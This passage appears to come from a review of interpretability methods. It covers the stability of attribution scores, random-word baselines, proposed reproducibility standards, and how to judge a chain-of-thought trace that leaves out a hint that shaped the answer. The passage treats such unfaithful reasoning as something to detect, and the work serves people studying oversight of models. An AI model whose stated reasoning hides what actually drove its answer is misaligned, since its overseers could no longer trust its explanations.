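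Bogaert and colleagues also show that two reasonable measures of stability can disagree. The first, their signal-to-noise ratio, divides the variance of the average scores across words by the average variance of each word's score across seeds. The second is the correlation of each copy's scores with the average scores. Suppose two copies score four words as (7, 9, 7, 9) and (1, 3, 1, 3), so both rank the second and fourth words highest. If they instead give (7, 3, 1, 9) and (1, 9, 7, 3), their patterns are quite different. The ratio is the same in both cases, because the averages are (4, 6, 4, 6) and each word varies by the same amount, but the correlation falls from 1 to 0.32. Bogaert and colleagues recommend the correlation for comparing set-ups, together with plots of the individual words.

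### Better than random words

Attribution scores can be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong. In Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, gradient-based scores for a film review highlight "a" and "movie", while attention-based scores highlight "gorgeous" and "seductive". To test such scores, Basu and Chakraborty keep the highest-scoring fifth of the words, delete the rest, and measure how much of the model's original confidence remains. If $s$ is the probability of the original answer, the retained share is

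$$\frac{s(\text{kept words}) - s(\text{no words})}{s(\text{all words}) - s(\text{no words})}$$

In their example, the probability is 0.78 with the whole review, 0.72 with only "gorgeous seductive" and 0.50 with no words, so the retained share is 0.22/0.28, or 79%. They repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of words, each the same size as the highlighted set. If the highlighted words beat 46 of the 50, the win rate is 92%.

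They also try replacing the other words with words from different texts instead of deleting them. In the example, the same highlighted words then retain 39% and win 68% of the time. For attention-based scores, switching from deletion to replacement moved the win rate across the researchers' 55% threshold in five of 28 comparisons, which covered seven models and four tasks. The largest change was from 86.4% to 42.6%, for a Llama model judging whether one sentence follows from another. CC-SHAP also relies on hiding parts of the prompt, so its results may depend on a similar choice.

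With deletion, the highlighted words did worse than random ones in 18 of 56 English set-ups, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. Seven of the 18 win rates were between 46% and 50%. With 500 examples each, chance might explain those seven, but it is less likely to explain the other 11.

Basu and Chakraborty applied the same idea to individual steps in chains of thought, using ten models and six tasks. They compared their test with ERASER, an established method that scores a deletion without a random baseline. The two methods disagreed in 44% of 120 set-ups, and in 92% of those cases only ERASER gave a positive result. For one Llama model sorting news articles, ERASER's score was 0.96 out of 1, but the win rate was only 36%. Removing almost any text damaged the answer, so the damage did not show that the chosen steps were especially important.

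### Proposed standards

Lee and colleagues want claims about a model's internals to meet the standards of other sciences. The claims should be falsifiable, predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed, and be reproducible, so that the method finds the same mechanism across runs and under small changes. Lee and colleagues cite a feature for refusing harmful requests that researchers found in chat-formatted text but that didn't carry over to web text. Repeating the original analysis on more chats would not have revealed this failure.

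The other proposals turn parts of this into numbers:

| Proposed check | Problem it can expose | Problem it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of circuits across resampled data | A circuit that depends on the sample | The same wrong circuit every time |
| Overlap of features across seeds | Features that depend on the starting point | Stable features that the model doesn't use |
| Tests on paraphrased prompts | A result tied to particular wording | A shortcut that works under every wording |
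| Comparison with random words | Scores no better than chance | Dependence on how the test removes words |

Gerasimov and colleagues show why a readable description can't replace these checks. They trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 network with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly, but far fewer features were stable when the training was repeated. Repeating an analysis would not expose the problem with gradient scores that highlight "a" and "movie" every time, but comparing them with a random baseline would.

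In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues propose a common framework with five dimensions of evaluation. Some of them also wrote *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. A common framework would make studies easier to compare, but a single threshold for all of them would be hard to justify. An index of 0.8 means something different for a circuit of 10 edges than for one of 1,000, and a similarity of 0.7 may be too low to support a claim about a feature's exact meaning.

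### When a trace and an internal measure disagree

Suppose a trace doesn't mention a professor's suggestion, but a circuit analysis finds an edge that carries information about the professor to the answer. A researcher might conclude that the trace is unfaithful. That conclusion has some support if the edge appears in 98 of 100 circuits from resampled data. If it appears in only 55, the analysis might not have found the edge with slightly different prompts. The trace may be just as variable, because another run might have mentioned the professor.

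Agreement can also mislead. Suppose an irrelevant edge has a 30% chance of appearing in the circuit from any one method. If seven methods made independent errors, at least one would include the edge 92% of the time. A researcher who tried all seven could usually find one that matched the trace and report only that one. Choosing the method before reading the trace would prevent this.

Noise in either measure also weakens the correlation between them across many questions, so a researcher needs to know how reliable each one is. Overlap figures for circuits or features don't provide this, because a figure such as an average Jaccard index of 0.56 describes how much sets of edges change, not how well a score separates one question from another. To estimate the reliability of the internal score, the researcher would have to calculate it several times for every question, with different resamples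 or seeds.

Doing this for both measures also shows where more effort would help. If the trace scores vary and the internal scores barely change, the researcher needs more runs or more graders. If two autoencoders produce different results for the same run, collecting more traces won't show which is right. The researcher could instead test the disputed feature directly, by suppressing it during that run and checking whether this changes the answer more than suppressing random features of similar strength does.
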